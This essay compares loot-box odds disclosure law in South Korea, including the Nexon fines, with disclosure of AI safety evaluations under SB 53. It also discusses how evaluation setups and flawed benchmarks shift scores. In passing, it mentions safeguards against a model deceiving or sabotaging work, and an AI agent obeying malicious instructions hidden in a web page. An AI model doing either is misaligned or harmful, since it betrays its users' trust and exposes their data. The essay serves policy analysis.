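If a developer published a false test result for an AI model below the 10²⁶ threshold in the American statutes, the FTC could in principle bring a case under general deception law, even though SB 53 did not apply. However, the FTC would have to show that the false claim was likely to affect customers' decisions. That is easy to show for loot box odds, and probably for a coding test score, but much harder for a virology score that few customers read and that mostly concerns other people's safety.

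### How South Korea's penalties escalate

The KFTC cases all concern deception. If a company merely fails to publish its odds, or publishes them incorrectly, GRAC, the game regulator, first asks it to correct the problem. If the company does nothing, the culture minister can issue a corrective order, and the company has seven days to comply and report back. Defying the order is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (roughly $13,000). GRAC can also have the game removed from app stores.

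The procedure for removing games used to include a corrective recommendation between GRAC's request and the minister's order. According to Law Firm LIN, the authorities have dropped this step, so a game can now disappear from app stores within two months of GRAC finding a violation. In July 2026 GRAC began proceedings to restrict a foreign game in this way. Removal is probably a much greater threat than the criminal fine, because a popular game can earn 20 million won very quickly. It also works against foreign companies whose executives will never appear in a Korean court.

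Min-ho reports that corrective requests resolve 95% of violations, and that only eight cases had led to prosecution or blocking by December 2025. This works well for players if most violations are careless mistakes. But a company that breaks the rule on purpose can sell loot boxes without publishing accurate odds until GRAC notices, then correct the disclosure and keep the money.

South Korea addressed part of this problem in August 2025 by making it easier for players to sue. Normally, someone who claims damages has to prove that the company was at fault, which is difficult when all the evidence is on the company's computers. Under the new rules, the company must prove that it acted neither intentionally nor negligently. If the exact loss is hard to calculate, the court can estimate it from the evidence. If the violation was intentional, the court can award up to three times the loss.

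Under these rules, the MapleStory player might have received up to 1.65 million won instead of 550,000, if the court had still put the loss at 5% of the purchases. That is 15% of what the player spent, still not much for a lawsuit that could last three years. The change in the burden of proof may matter more. Yoon & Yang advise companies to keep detailed records of how they design, test and change their random items, because a company without records would struggle to prove its innocence. An AI law with the same burden of proof would give developers a strong reason to record every evaluation they ran, including the ones they left out of the system card.

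The government also wants to fine companies immediately. In December 2025 President Lee Jae-myung complained that the authorities were pleading with companies, and said, "Companies violate because the expected profit exceeds the penalty." A week later Kim Seong-hoe, a member of the governing party, introduced a bill to allow surcharges of up to 3% of annual sales or 1 billion won (about $700,000). The bill would let the authorities impose a surcharge as soon as they found a violation, even if the company then corrected it. It does not seem to have passed by August 2026, since Law Firm LIN's account of the sanctions available that month includes no such surcharge.

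Immediate fines would ensure that first offences were punished, but they would also penalise companies for typing errors. Min-ho notes that small differences between published and actual odds can come from rounding or unusual cases in the software. Regulators could reasonably keep the warning for small errors that companies report themselves, and impose fines for large or concealed errors.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

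OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, soon alleged that the release broke the law. Its complaint concerned the requirement that large developers follow their own frontier AI frameworks, not a false score.

OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity under its framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring, for any model at that level, safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but conceded that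 the framework's wording was ambiguous.

California's Attorney General, the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action appears to have followed.

A case would have been difficult to win. If OpenAI had disputed that the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the Attorney General would first have had to show that it was. The court would then have had to decide what the framework meant. Judges often interpret an ambiguous sentence in a contract against the party that wrote it, but a framework is not a contract, and a court might not have done the same. Even if the judge had accepted OpenAI's interpretation, the two sides could still have disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy, because evaluations only provide an estimate of it.

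OpenAI's interpretation may well be what it originally meant, but readers should not have to learn this after the release. OpenAI could have rewritten the sentence beforehand and published its reasons. SB 53's good-faith exception applies to false statements, not to a developer's failure to follow its framework, so an honest misreading would not automatically excuse a breach. Still, the law gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which are hard to violate. South Korea avoids this problem with loot boxes by having the government write the rule and GRAC explain it.

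SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the threshold is high. The theft of a model's weights, for example, qualifies only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The state judged that one incident in 2026 fell below the threshold. A developer could not be penalized for failing to report such an incident, even if other developers could learn from it.

### The penalty caps for AI developers

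California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, depending on how serious it is. The penalty covers failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. It applies only to large developers. SB 53 also forbids smaller frontier developers to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but sets no penalty if they do.

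New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed limits of $10 million and $30 million, but later amendments reduced them. Fines under the EU's AI Act can be much larger, because the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

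For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion. To reach that amount, California would have to prove 1,500 violations and win the maximum penalty for each. If a developer repeats one false result in a system card, a blog post and a summary for the state, it is uncertain whether a court would count three violations or one. Even a hundred violations would cost the developer at most $100 million.

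### Whether penalties exceed the gains

When the KFTC fined Nexon, it estimated that cube sales from September 2010 to March 2021 totaled 550 billion won. Its lawyers gave a figure of 537 billion in court in 2026. The fine was 2.1% of the first figure. The fine and the mediation settlement together came to about 33.5 billion won, or 6.1% of that figure.

Most of those sales were not a gain from deception, since players would have bought many cubes anyway. The best available guide to the gain is the 5% refund the court ordered, though the judges chose that figure for fairness and were not estimating Nexon's profit. Five percent of all cube sales is 27.5 billion won, so on this rough estimate Nexon eventually paid slightly more than it gained.

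If deception gains a company 27.5 billion won and getting caught costs it 33.5 billion in total, deception is profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 82%. A delay before the fine makes it more profitable. Money that Nexon earned in 2012 and invested at 3% a year would have grown by 43% by the time it was fined in 2024.

The same calculation shows why refunds alone do not deter. Suppose a company gains 10 billion won from false odds and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught. If it only has to return the money, it keeps 7.5 billion on average. To remove the expected profit, the authorities would need to add a fine of 30 billion won to the refund, so that the company would pay 40 billion if caught.

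AI penalties look much weaker by comparison. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. A $1 million penalty is 0.002% of that, or about ten and a half minutes of revenue.

| Cost | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nexon's fine | Cube sales, 2010 to 2021 | 2.1% |
| Nexon's fine and mediation settlement | Cube sales, 2010 to 2021 | 6.1% |
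| Largest surcharge in the Korean bill based on sales | One year's company sales | 3% |
| Largest EU fine based on turnover | One year's company turnover | 3% |
| One maximum SB 53 penalty | OpenAI's annualised revenue | 0.002% |

These shares are not strictly comparable, because Nexon's are based on more than ten years of sales of a single product. Deterrence depends on the gain from the false statement, which for an AI developer would usually come from avoiding a delay. Suppose a new model will bring in a tenth of OpenAI's revenue, or $5 billion a year, and an honest result would delay its release by a week while staff improved the safeguards. The delay would cost about $96 million in revenue. The loss could be much smaller, because some customers would keep paying for the old model, but even if the state were certain to discover the false statement, the loss would have to be almost a hundred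 times smaller before a $1 million penalty outweighed it.

Even a law with a low penalty cap is probably enough to make a company publish a document that costs little to write, particularly if the company has no strong reason to withhold it. Such a law is least likely to work when an accurate result would delay an important release, which is also when the public most needs the result.

### Refunds and reputation

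A common reply is that companies fear scandal more than fines. Nexon's experience partly supports this. A week after the KFTC announced its penalty, Nexon said it would stop selling cubes and let players change their bonuses with currency earned in the game (Asia Business Daily's *Over 10 Billion Won Fine Imposed, MapleStory Management Announces*). Cubes had brought in 30% of MapleStory's sales. Nexon presumably hoped to replace some of that income, but giving them up could easily have cost more than the 11.6 billion won penalty. In the Idle RPG case, Nexon offered full refunds before the KFTC imposed any penalty over that game.

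But the fine and the scandal were connected. The KFTC's findings gave the public a detailed official account of what Nexon had done, including its internal messages. By the time Nexon offered refunds in 2026, the KFTC had fined it twice, it had been through years of lawsuits, and the president was calling for heavier penalties. Refunds may also help a company in court. Asia Business Daily's *Verdict Postponed Twice... Can Nexon Reduce the 11.6 Billion Won Fine?* suggests efforts to prevent another violation could affect the size of the fine. A company that pays quickly in these circumstances may be responding to the law as much as to its customers.

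The risk to reputation also failed to prevent the earlier conduct. Reputational damage, like a fine, comes only after someone finds the false figure. Nexon kept the cube odds secret through the Sudden Attack fine of 2018, and two years after the cube fine it hid the correction in its new game. Webzen also faced public criticism but refunded very few players.

Refunds would play almost no part in enforcement against AI developers. A player who bought a loot box with a false drop rate got less than they paid for, but someone who subscribes to a chatbot with a false virology score still gets one that works well and may even be more capable than the system card described. The people at risk are not customers, so they have no purchase to refund.

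Reputation could matter more, since large businesses and governments buy from these companies and employees may care a great deal about safety. A developer caught inventing a result could lose contracts and staff. But outsiders find it hard to judge disputes like the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, which involved two readings of one sentence in a technical document. MapleStory players were angry because they could easily understand that they had paid for something they had no chance of getting. An argument about elicitation is unlikely to cause the same anger, even if the consequences are more serious.

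### False figures that nobody found

These cases only cover companies that got caught, so they don't show how often companies publish false odds. They are also unlikely to be typical. MapleStory had a large and organised community, and several of the false figures were for outcomes whose real chance was zero, which is easier to prove than a chance of 0.9% in a game that promises 1%. A small cut to the odds in a less popular game could probably go unnoticed for as long as the game lasted. Even in MapleStory, one of South Korea's best-known games, the secret changes to the cubes went on for more than ten years.

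The official relief centre for players was handling three cases of suspected false odds in June 2026, according to Law Firm LIN. This could mean that few companies publish false odds, or that players rarely have enough evidence to complain. The number of fines doesn't show which is true either, because it depends on how hard the regulator looks for violations, as do GRAC's violation counts.

A random check would give a much better estimate of how often disclosures are wrong. Random sampling of American food labels in 1994 revealed an error rate that counting prosecutions could not have revealed. A Korean regulator could do the same by choosing a hundred loot boxes at random and comparing the published odds with the settings in the software. A similar check of AI evaluations would have to begin with a list of the results developers had produced, including unpublished ones, and no American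 law requires developers to publish such a list.

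## Studies of whether published figures change behaviour

About a fifth of Chinese loot box buyers who had seen published odds said they spent less as a result. In experiments, which provide better evidence that odds matter, people offered much less for a lottery when they saw its full odds than when they saw vaguer odds. AI evaluation results have different readers from loot box odds, and most people a dangerous model could harm never chose to use it.

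### What Chinese players said

*Opening Pandora's Loot Box* (Xiao, Fraser and Newall, 2022) surveyed 879 adult players in mainland China in early 2021, almost four years after the country's disclosure law took effect. The researchers recruited mainly through gaming forums, so most of the sample were male students, and the average age was 23. Of the 428 players who had bought loot boxes in the previous year, 362 (84.6%) had seen published odds.

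The researchers asked these 362 buyers whether the odds had affected their purchases. Most (72.4%) said no, 19.3% said they had bought fewer loot boxes and spent less, and 8.3% said they had bought more. Buying more isn't necessarily irrational, since a player may find the odds better than expected.

The survey can't show that the odds caused any of these changes, because it had no comparison group of players who hadn't seen odds, and people are often wrong about why they spend money. The 19.3% figure may also miss the players whom the odds affected most, because it excludes 291 participants who had seen odds but hadn't bought a loot box in the past year. Many of them probably never bought loot boxes anyway, but this group would include anyone whom the odds had persuaded to stop completely.

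The share of buyers who cut back is also a poor measure of how much money was saved. Participants spent an average of 1,113 yuan (about $170) a year on loot boxes, but one reported spending 64,800 yuan (about $10,000). The British charity GambleAware (2021) published a report estimating that about 5% of buyers may generate half of loot box revenue. If those buyers ignore the odds, total spending could barely change even if many other players cut back.

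Xiao and colleagues suggest that disclosing odds may have little effect because players want other information, such as the total cost of a competitive account. Gamblers seem to have a similar problem. *Gambling Commission Research Says Available Information Is Not Informed Choice* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Britain's Gambling Commission found customers don't always feel informed even when information is available.

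### Experiments on hiding the odds

*What drives demand for loot boxes?* (Cordes, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Werner, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with 617 British adults. Participants saw five lotteries and named the most they would pay for each, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. Every lottery had a 1% chance of paying a jackpot of 100 to 180 coins and a larger chance of paying 10 coins, and otherwise paid nothing.

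The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four presentations. The first gave the full odds. The second gave only the combined chance of winning either prize, which resembles publishing odds for a whole grade of items. The third gave the full odds and the five best results from 400 draws, much as games announce other players' rare wins. The fourth gave the combined chance and the selected wins.

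Vague odds can make a lottery seem worth much more than it is. Suppose a lottery has a 1% chance of paying 120 coins and a 29% chance of paying 10, which makes it worth 4.1 coins on average. A buyer told only of a 30% chance of "either 10 or 120 coins" may assume the two prizes are equally likely, which would make it worth 19.5 coins. Participants did tend to split the chance roughly evenly. They offered 45% more than people who saw the full odds, and twice as much when they also saw the selected wins.

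In *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025), Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues then paired 401 sellers with 401 buyers and let the sellers choose how to present the lotteries. Sellers chose to give vague odds, show selected wins or do both in 77% to 91% of cases, depending on which options they had. Buyers offered four to six times a lottery's average payout when they saw these presentations, compared with about three times when they saw only the full odds.

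| What buyers saw | Extra offered, compared with full odds alone (Cordes and colleagues) | Extra offered, compared with full odds alone (Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Full odds and selected wins | 43% | 29% |
| Vague odds | 45% | 58% |
| Vague odds and selected wins | 100% | 82% |

The earlier experiment supports a causal claim because participants were randomly assigned what they saw. In the later one, sellers chose what buyers saw, so comparing buyers gives weaker evidence of cause. That experiment still shows how readily ordinary people obscure the odds when they stand to gain, even though none of the sellers could state a false probability.

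Both experiments support South Korea's rule that companies must give odds for each item instead of each grade. They give less support to the idea that publishing odds is enough. Even buyers who saw the full odds offered far more than a lottery's average payout. Seeing selected wins also raised offers, even when participants had the full odds and knew exactly how the researchers had picked the wins.

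In a follow-up with 414 people, Cordes and colleagues still showed participants vague odds and selected wins, but also gave them unbiased information and told them that the prizes weren't equally likely. Participants became less optimistic about winning the jackpot, but the amount they would pay did not fall significantly. A company that publishes accurate odds on a website while highlighting other players' wins in its game may therefore change players' beliefs without changing their spending.

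These were short online studies with small cash prizes, and participants had no favourite character to try to win or friends to compete with. Cordes and colleagues argue that real games probably distort decisions more. That is plausible, but regular players may also know a game's odds much better than participants know the odds of an abstract lottery they have just been shown.

A study of real spending before and after a disclosure law would give more direct evidence. It would need companies' sales records from before the law, and preferably a comparison with games that already published their odds, since spending might fall at the same time for other reasons. Xiao and Park want laws to require companies to provide such data, and want governments to work with researchers before a new measure takes effect. South Korea's law would have suited this kind of study because some games there already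 published odds under the industry's own rules.

### What a seller can gain from false odds

The experiments concerned vague odds, but a company can also publish false ones. *Loot Box Pricing and Design*, by Chen and co-authors (2021), models how a company should price loot boxes. Cordes and colleagues note that it assumes players maximise expected utility, roughly meaning they weight each reward's value to them by its probability. A simple example using the same assumption shows why a company might lie.

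Suppose 1,000 players each value a sword at €100, and a loot box has a 1% chance of containing it. The box is worth €1 to each player. If the company falsely publishes a drop rate of 2%, players will pay €2. If everyone buys one box, the company collects €2,000 instead of €1,000 and still gives out about ten swords. A digital sword costs almost nothing to copy, so nearly all the extra money is profit.

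Suppose the company must publish the true odds, but only a fifth of players read them and the rest assume a 2% chance. At €2 the company loses the 200 readers but earns €1,600 from the other 800 players. At €1 it sells to all 1,000 and earns €1,000. It will keep the higher price, so the readers avoid a bad deal without helping anyone else. In this example, the company would cut its price only if more than half of players read the odds.

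Even a few people who read the published odds could have much more influence if they were heavy spenders, because the company would lose more if they left. But GambleAware reports that almost a third of the highest-spending 5% have gambling problems, and those players may find it hard to act on what they read.

Players who read the odds also share them with others. If a popular guide includes the 1% figure, thousands of players may learn it without opening the odds page. A false figure would spread the same way, so a company could mislead most of its players with a table few of them had seen. This is a good reason to require accurate odds even if surveys find that most players ignore them.

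### The British research on children

In December 2026 the British government published research on how well the industry's protections work for children. DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026), a press release from the ministry responsible for games, reports that 45% of the nearly 2,500 children surveyed had spent money on loot boxes. The researchers also surveyed more than 2,300 parents, and a third lacked even a basic understanding of loot boxes. Parents generally knew about parental controls but not about the risks.

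PUBLIC, the consultancy that ran the project, describes its methods in *Lootboxes* (2026). Besides the surveys, it carried out two smaller studies of 20 cases each to examine whether controls, information and refunds worked in practice. Far more children reported spending money on loot boxes than parents acknowledged. Many parents had bought loot boxes for their children, but far fewer had agreed spending limits with them.

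This research tests a much wider set of protections than odds disclosure and has no comparison group of children without them. The 45% figure therefore doesn't show that published odds fail to reduce spending. It also doesn't show that the share of children who pay has doubled from the earlier 22.9%, because the two surveys may have covered different ages and used different questions. Britain is a poor place to test odds disclosure, since so few games there publish all their odds.

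The government wants children to have access to loot boxes only with the permission of a parent who understands the risks. A parent who doesn't know what a loot box is won't learn much from a drop rate of 0.05%, so a plain explanation and a spending limit would probably help more.

### Who acts on AI evaluation results

The clearest evidence that people read AI developers' safety documents is that specialists have publicly responded to them. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex led OpenAI to concede that its framework was ambiguous, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index prompted some developers to disclose more.

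Neither case shows a developer making a model safer because someone read its system card. Such an effect would be hard for outsiders to detect, because a developer might improve a model before release to avoid publishing a bad result.

Other readers have reasons to use evaluation results, but often not the results about catastrophic risk:

- A business customer may care whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, since that could expose the company's own data. The model's virology score probably won't affect its choice.
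- An insurer could charge more for covering a riskier model or require better tests. It has little reason to do either for harms that its policy excludes, and insurers often exclude or cap very large losses.
- An investor may worry that a bad result will delay a release or lead to lawsuits. This could make the investor demand better safeguards, or prefer that the company say as little as possible.

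Researchers and journalists have more reason to look at catastrophic risk, and can explain a 200-page card to people who will never read it, but they depend on others to act. Regulators can act directly, but under SB 53 California can penalise a developer for releasing a model with an alarming but honestly reported result only if the release breaks the developer's own framework.

The loot box experiments suggest that the way safety results are published could mislead even expert readers. A statement that a model is "below our threshold" resembles vague odds, because it doesn't show whether the model was far below the threshold or almost over it. Publishing only a few reassuring tests resembles showing selected wins. Experts may be harder to mislead than the experiments' participants, but the experiments didn't test this.

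### Who bears the harm

Someone who learns that a loot box has poor odds can choose not to buy it. This protection is incomplete, especially for children and people with gambling problems, but the person who reads the odds is usually the one who benefits from acting on them.

Self-interested customers have little reason to choose a chatbot for its lower catastrophic risk. Suppose one chatbot adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is one extra death a year on average. If everyone in the world is equally exposed, a user's own added risk of death is about 1 in 8 billion a year. Almost any difference in price or convenience would matter more to that user. Switching to a safer chatbot wouldn't protect them either, since an attacker could still use the dangerous one.

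The Chinese survey is a poor guide to whether AI disclosure will work. If only a fifth of buyers respond to loot box odds, most players remain unprotected. But AI disclosure could succeed even if no ordinary customer read a system card, provided that a regulator or the developer's own staff acted on the results. Getting every customer to read one would not guarantee success.

### Whether disclosure replaces stricter rules

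Critics of disclosure argue that governments adopt it to avoid doing anything more effective, and Britain is their best example. A committee of MPs called for the government to regulate loot boxes under gambling law and ban their sale to children, as Esports News UK reports, but in 2022 the government declined to change the law. According to PC Gamer's *UK Government's loot box inquiry says no changes to law*, the responsible minister, Nadine Dorries, said it would be "premature" to legislate before trying stronger industry measures, but warned that the government might do so if those measures failed.

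After the industry's principles took full effect, Xiao and Lund found in *Assessing compliance with UK loot box industry self-regulation* that none of the top games with loot boxes sought explicit parental consent before letting under-18s buy loot boxes. They advise governments not to rely on self-regulation. In December 2026 the government responded to its own research by asking the industry for another plan, due in late January 2027 (Tupikova, *UK Loot Box Plan*, 2026). It again said it would consider legislation if progress was too slow, more than four years after the previous warning.

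Some critics want limits on the loot boxes themselves, which would protect players who never read the odds. In *Probability disclosures are not enough*, Xiao and Newall (2022) propose capping the number of loot boxes in a game and the number of rewards in each box, and making every reward equally likely. They also suggest boxes that run out, so that a player who spends a fixed amount is certain to get every reward.

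Defenders of disclosure can reply that stricter rules may not have been available. The British government had not established that loot boxes cause gambling-related harm, which made a ban harder to justify. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues think their results support transparency requirements more than bans. A government can also combine disclosure with other measures. GambleAware's report recommended disclosing full odds together with enforceable age ratings, spending limits and prices in real money.

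Disclosure doesn't always stop governments from adding stricter rules. South Korea replaced self-regulation with a law, then made it easier for players to claim damages. The European Commission has proposed published odds for adults and a ban on selling loot boxes to minors.

A critic could apply the same argument to California's AI law, SB 53, and say that it lets politicians claim to have dealt with catastrophic risk while developers still choose their own tests. But SB 53 did not displace the more demanding SB 1047, which the governor had already vetoed. Without SB 53, California might have had no law on the subject.

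Britain's main mistake in trying disclosure first was that it never said what would count as failure. It declined to set a compliance standard before Xiao and Lund collected their data, so even their finding that only 8.6% of games published all their odds didn't automatically lead to a law. Illinois has avoided this problem for audits by setting a date in law. Large AI developers there must hire independent auditors from 2028, even if nobody has decided by then that disclosure alone has failed.

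## How a published figure can be tested

Players can test a published drop rate by opening boxes and counting their wins. Detecting a large discrepancy takes a few hundred draws, but detecting a small one takes tens of thousands. An AI evaluation score is an estimate, so outsiders can judge it only if they know how the developer produced it.

### How many draws it takes

If a company publishes a drop rate of 1%, 100 draws without a win don't show that the figure is false, since a true 1% rate produces that result 37% of the time. Two or fewer wins in 1,000 draws would be strong evidence that the real rate is lower, because that result occurs about 0.3% of the time at a real rate of 1% and about 68% of the time at a real rate of 0.2%.

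Smaller lies are much harder to catch. To test a published rate *p₀* against a suspected real rate *p₁*, the number of draws needed is roughly:

*n* ≈ [1.96√(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)) + 0.84√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*))]² / (*p₀* − *p₁*)²

The 1.96 means the test wrongly flags an honest company 5% of the time, counting results that are too high as well as too low. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of catching a company whose real rate is *p₁*. If the published rate is 1% and the real rate is 0.8%, the top of the fraction is about 0.0729 and the bottom is 0.000004, so the test needs about 18,000 draws. That many draws would produce about 180 wins on average at 1% and about 144 at 0.8%. Either total typically varies by 12 or 13 through luck.

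Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of draws needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. The costs below assume $1.50 a draw, about the price of a MapleStory cube.

| Real rate, if the company publishes 1% | Draws needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 370 | $560 |
| 0.5% | 2,600 | $3,900 |
| 0.8% | 18,000 | $27,000 |
| 0.9% | 75,000 | $110,000 |

One determined player could therefore show that a reward never drops, but hardly anyone could afford to prove alone that a published 1% chance is really 0.9%. The smaller lie can still earn a lot for a company that sells millions of boxes.

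A regulator also shouldn't fine a company for failing one such test. If it tested 100 loot boxes with accurate published odds this way, about five would fail. It could sensibly use a failed test as a reason to demand the company's own records.

### Pooled records, server logs and source code

Players can share the cost of a test by pooling their draws, but the result will be misleading if unlucky players are more likely to report theirs. If 10,000 players each open 1,000 boxes and the true odds are 1%, about 27 of them will get two wins or fewer. Those 27 are the most likely to complain online, and a collection of their complaints would make an honest company look guilty. For the test to be fair, players have to decide in advance who takes part and then count everyone's results.

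MapleStory players pooled their results for years. *Learnings From The Case of Maple Refugees* (Park, Denoo and colleagues, 2023) describes a chart from February 2020 in which a player estimated the odds of the bonuses from a paid upgrade system. Nexon had not published those odds. When it did a year later, players used the chart to dispute its figures.

Those years of testing still missed that Nexon had capped some bonuses, including extra damage against boss monsters, which players badly wanted. Nexon's disclosure revealed the caps. Draws alone are a poor way to find this kind of limit, because after *n* draws without a success, a tester can rule out only rates above about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Ten thousand failures show that the rate is probably below 0.03%, but it could be 0.01% or zero.

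Combinations are much harder to test. Suppose a bonus has a 2% chance of appearing on each of an item's three lines. It will appear on all three about once in 125,000 attempts. Players would have to spend more than $500,000 on about 375,000 attempts, without ever seeing that combination, before they could reasonably conclude that the company had made it impossible.

Server logs solve the problem of small samples, because they cover every draw. With 10 million logged draws, an auditor could usually tell a drop rate of 1% from one of 0.99%. But the company keeps the logs, so the auditor needs some assurance that they are complete. One check is to compare them with results recorded independently by a group of players.

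An auditor can read the intended rate from the source code without sampling, but needs the version that was running during the period being audited. A code review can also catch mistakes that a table of odds would not show. In MapleStory: Idle RPG, according to GosuGamers, a programmer wrote "less than" where the formula needed "less than or equal to", so the highest value could not appear. Nexon fixed this after about a month, so an auditor who later inspected only the current code would have missed the mistake.

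Testing can't help if the published figure is too vague. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues give the example of EA Sports FC, which publishes odds for ranges of footballer strength. Players could confirm the odds for a range, but they have no published figure to test for a particular footballer.

### Testing a rate that changes

If the real rate changes as a player keeps drawing, pooled results can match the published rate even though the disclosure is false. Suppose a company publishes a flat 1%, but the real rate is zero for a player's first 50 draws and 2% for the next 50, a simpler version of what Webzen did. If 100 players each make 100 draws, they will get about 100 wins in 10,000 draws, which matches the published rate, but a player who stopped after 50 draws would have had no chance of winning.

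Players could expose the company with the same data if they had numbered their draws. The first 50 draws of all 100 players would add up to 5,000 draws without a win, which is practically impossible at a 1% rate. Players also need to record whether they had met any condition that affects the rate, and the date of each draw, because a company might change the rate during the test.

Where the rate depends on the individual player, GRAC tells companies to show each player the current probability. Outsiders can test these figures by recording the displayed probability and the result of every draw, then comparing the sum of the probabilities with the number of wins. If the probabilities for 10,000 draws add up to 300, players should get about 300 wins. Testers should then repeat the check for new players, heavy spenders and other groups, since a company could give one group worse odds than it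 displays and another group better odds while keeping the total correct.

### Attempts and sample size in AI evaluations

Evaluation scores raise a similar problem, because a developer can truthfully report very different scores for the same model. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a cyberattack task on each attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the developer could report either figure.

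Which figure is more useful depends on how much the attacker loses when an attempt fails. Someone looking for a software flaw may be able to try 20 times and see immediately which attempt worked, so 64% is the better guide. If each failure ruins weeks of laboratory work, 5% may be more useful.

Readers can't convert between a model's score with one attempt per task and its score with several attempts unless they know the results for each task. An average of 5% might mean that the model has a 5% chance of completing every task, or that it always completes 5% of the tasks and never completes the rest. In the second case, the score would still be 5% after 20 attempts at each task. A developer therefore needs to publish how many attempts the model had at each task and how often it succeeded.

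The precision of a score also depends on the number of questions. If a model answers a fraction *p* of *N* questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For a score of 60% on 50 questions, that is about 14 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 1,000 questions, which is expensive if experts have to write them.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) observed that developers often left this margin out of ordinary question-and-answer tests, though Meta had included it for its Llama 3 models. The usual formula for the margin also performs badly on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated thousands of tests of models whose true ability they knew. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and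 with fewer questions they did so even less often.

The formula fails most badly when a model gets everything wrong, which is the result a developer would most like to report from a test of dangerous skills. If a model fails all 20 tasks, or a player opens 20 loot boxes and wins nothing, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if success were impossible. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, allows a true success rate of up to about 16%.

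Even a correct margin of error covers only chance variation in which questions the test contains and how the model answers them. It also assumes that the questions are independent, but ten questions about the same passage provide less information than ten about different passages. It doesn't cover the effect of changing how the model is tested, which can be just as large.

### How the setup changes the score

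*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), shows how hard it can be to reproduce a score. CAIS tried to repeat OpenAI's results for three GPT-5.4 models on a software engineering test. It used two scaffolds, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. One was Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the other gave the models only a command line.

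| Model | Command line only | Codex | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

CAIS got lower scores than OpenAI in every case, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's figures were false. Changing the scaffold changed the largest model's score by about four points and the smallest's by almost 15, so no standard correction would make the scores comparable. It also changed the order of the two smaller models, since nano scored higher than mini with Codex but lower in the other two columns.

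Hardware can also affect the result. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, with six different allowances of computing resources, keeping the tasks and the rest of the setup the same. The model succeeded more often with more resources. Under a strict limit, a brief jump in memory use could shut down an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

Developers want a system card to show high scores for coding, which help sell the model, and low scores for dangerous skills, because high ones could delay its release. A developer could allow 20 attempts and generous resources in coding tests but one attempt and strictly limited resources in cyberattack tests. Readers would notice this if the developer had to publish the setup for both.

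### What Epoch AI publishes with a score

The research group Epoch AI runs its own tests of many companies' models and publishes unusually full details of its methods. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* described a test of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, then tries to fix it. Hidden automated checks determine whether it succeeded.

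This coding test is relevant to safety because OpenAI tracks how well models can do software engineering on their own as part of its framework for catastrophic risks. Epoch AI describes the prompt, the tools, the limit on how much text a model can process, and the environment the model works in. It blocks internet access and deletes the later history of each project so that a model can't look up the human programmers' solution.

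It also discloses that it uses only 484 of the 500 problems because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. The real effect is probably tiny. One model's score on a public leaderboard would change from 59.9% to 59.8%. Similarly, OpenAI used 477 problems for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Readers can use these counts to calculate the most that the exclusions could change a score.

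In February 2026, Epoch AI improved its scaffold and environment and raised its limits. It then retested important models, and their scores rose significantly although the models had not changed. By default, its graph now shows only the new results. Mixing them with the old ones would have shown readers a jump in ability that never happened.

### Wrong answers and questions seen in training

SWE-bench Verified isn't a good test, even though Epoch AI's account is careful. Epoch AI labels the test "Flawed" and has estimated that 5–10% of the problems contain errors. OpenAI, which created this version of the test in 2024, stopped using it in February 2026.

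OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. In one, the hidden checks required a specific function name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix could still fail.

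Those 82 problems are 16% of the whole test, well above Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI left 362 problems unaudited. Epoch AI and OpenAI may have had different standards for an error. A model that could not solve any of the 82 would score at most about 84%. A developer that set a danger threshold at 90% on such a test could truthfully report that its model was below the threshold, however capable the model became.

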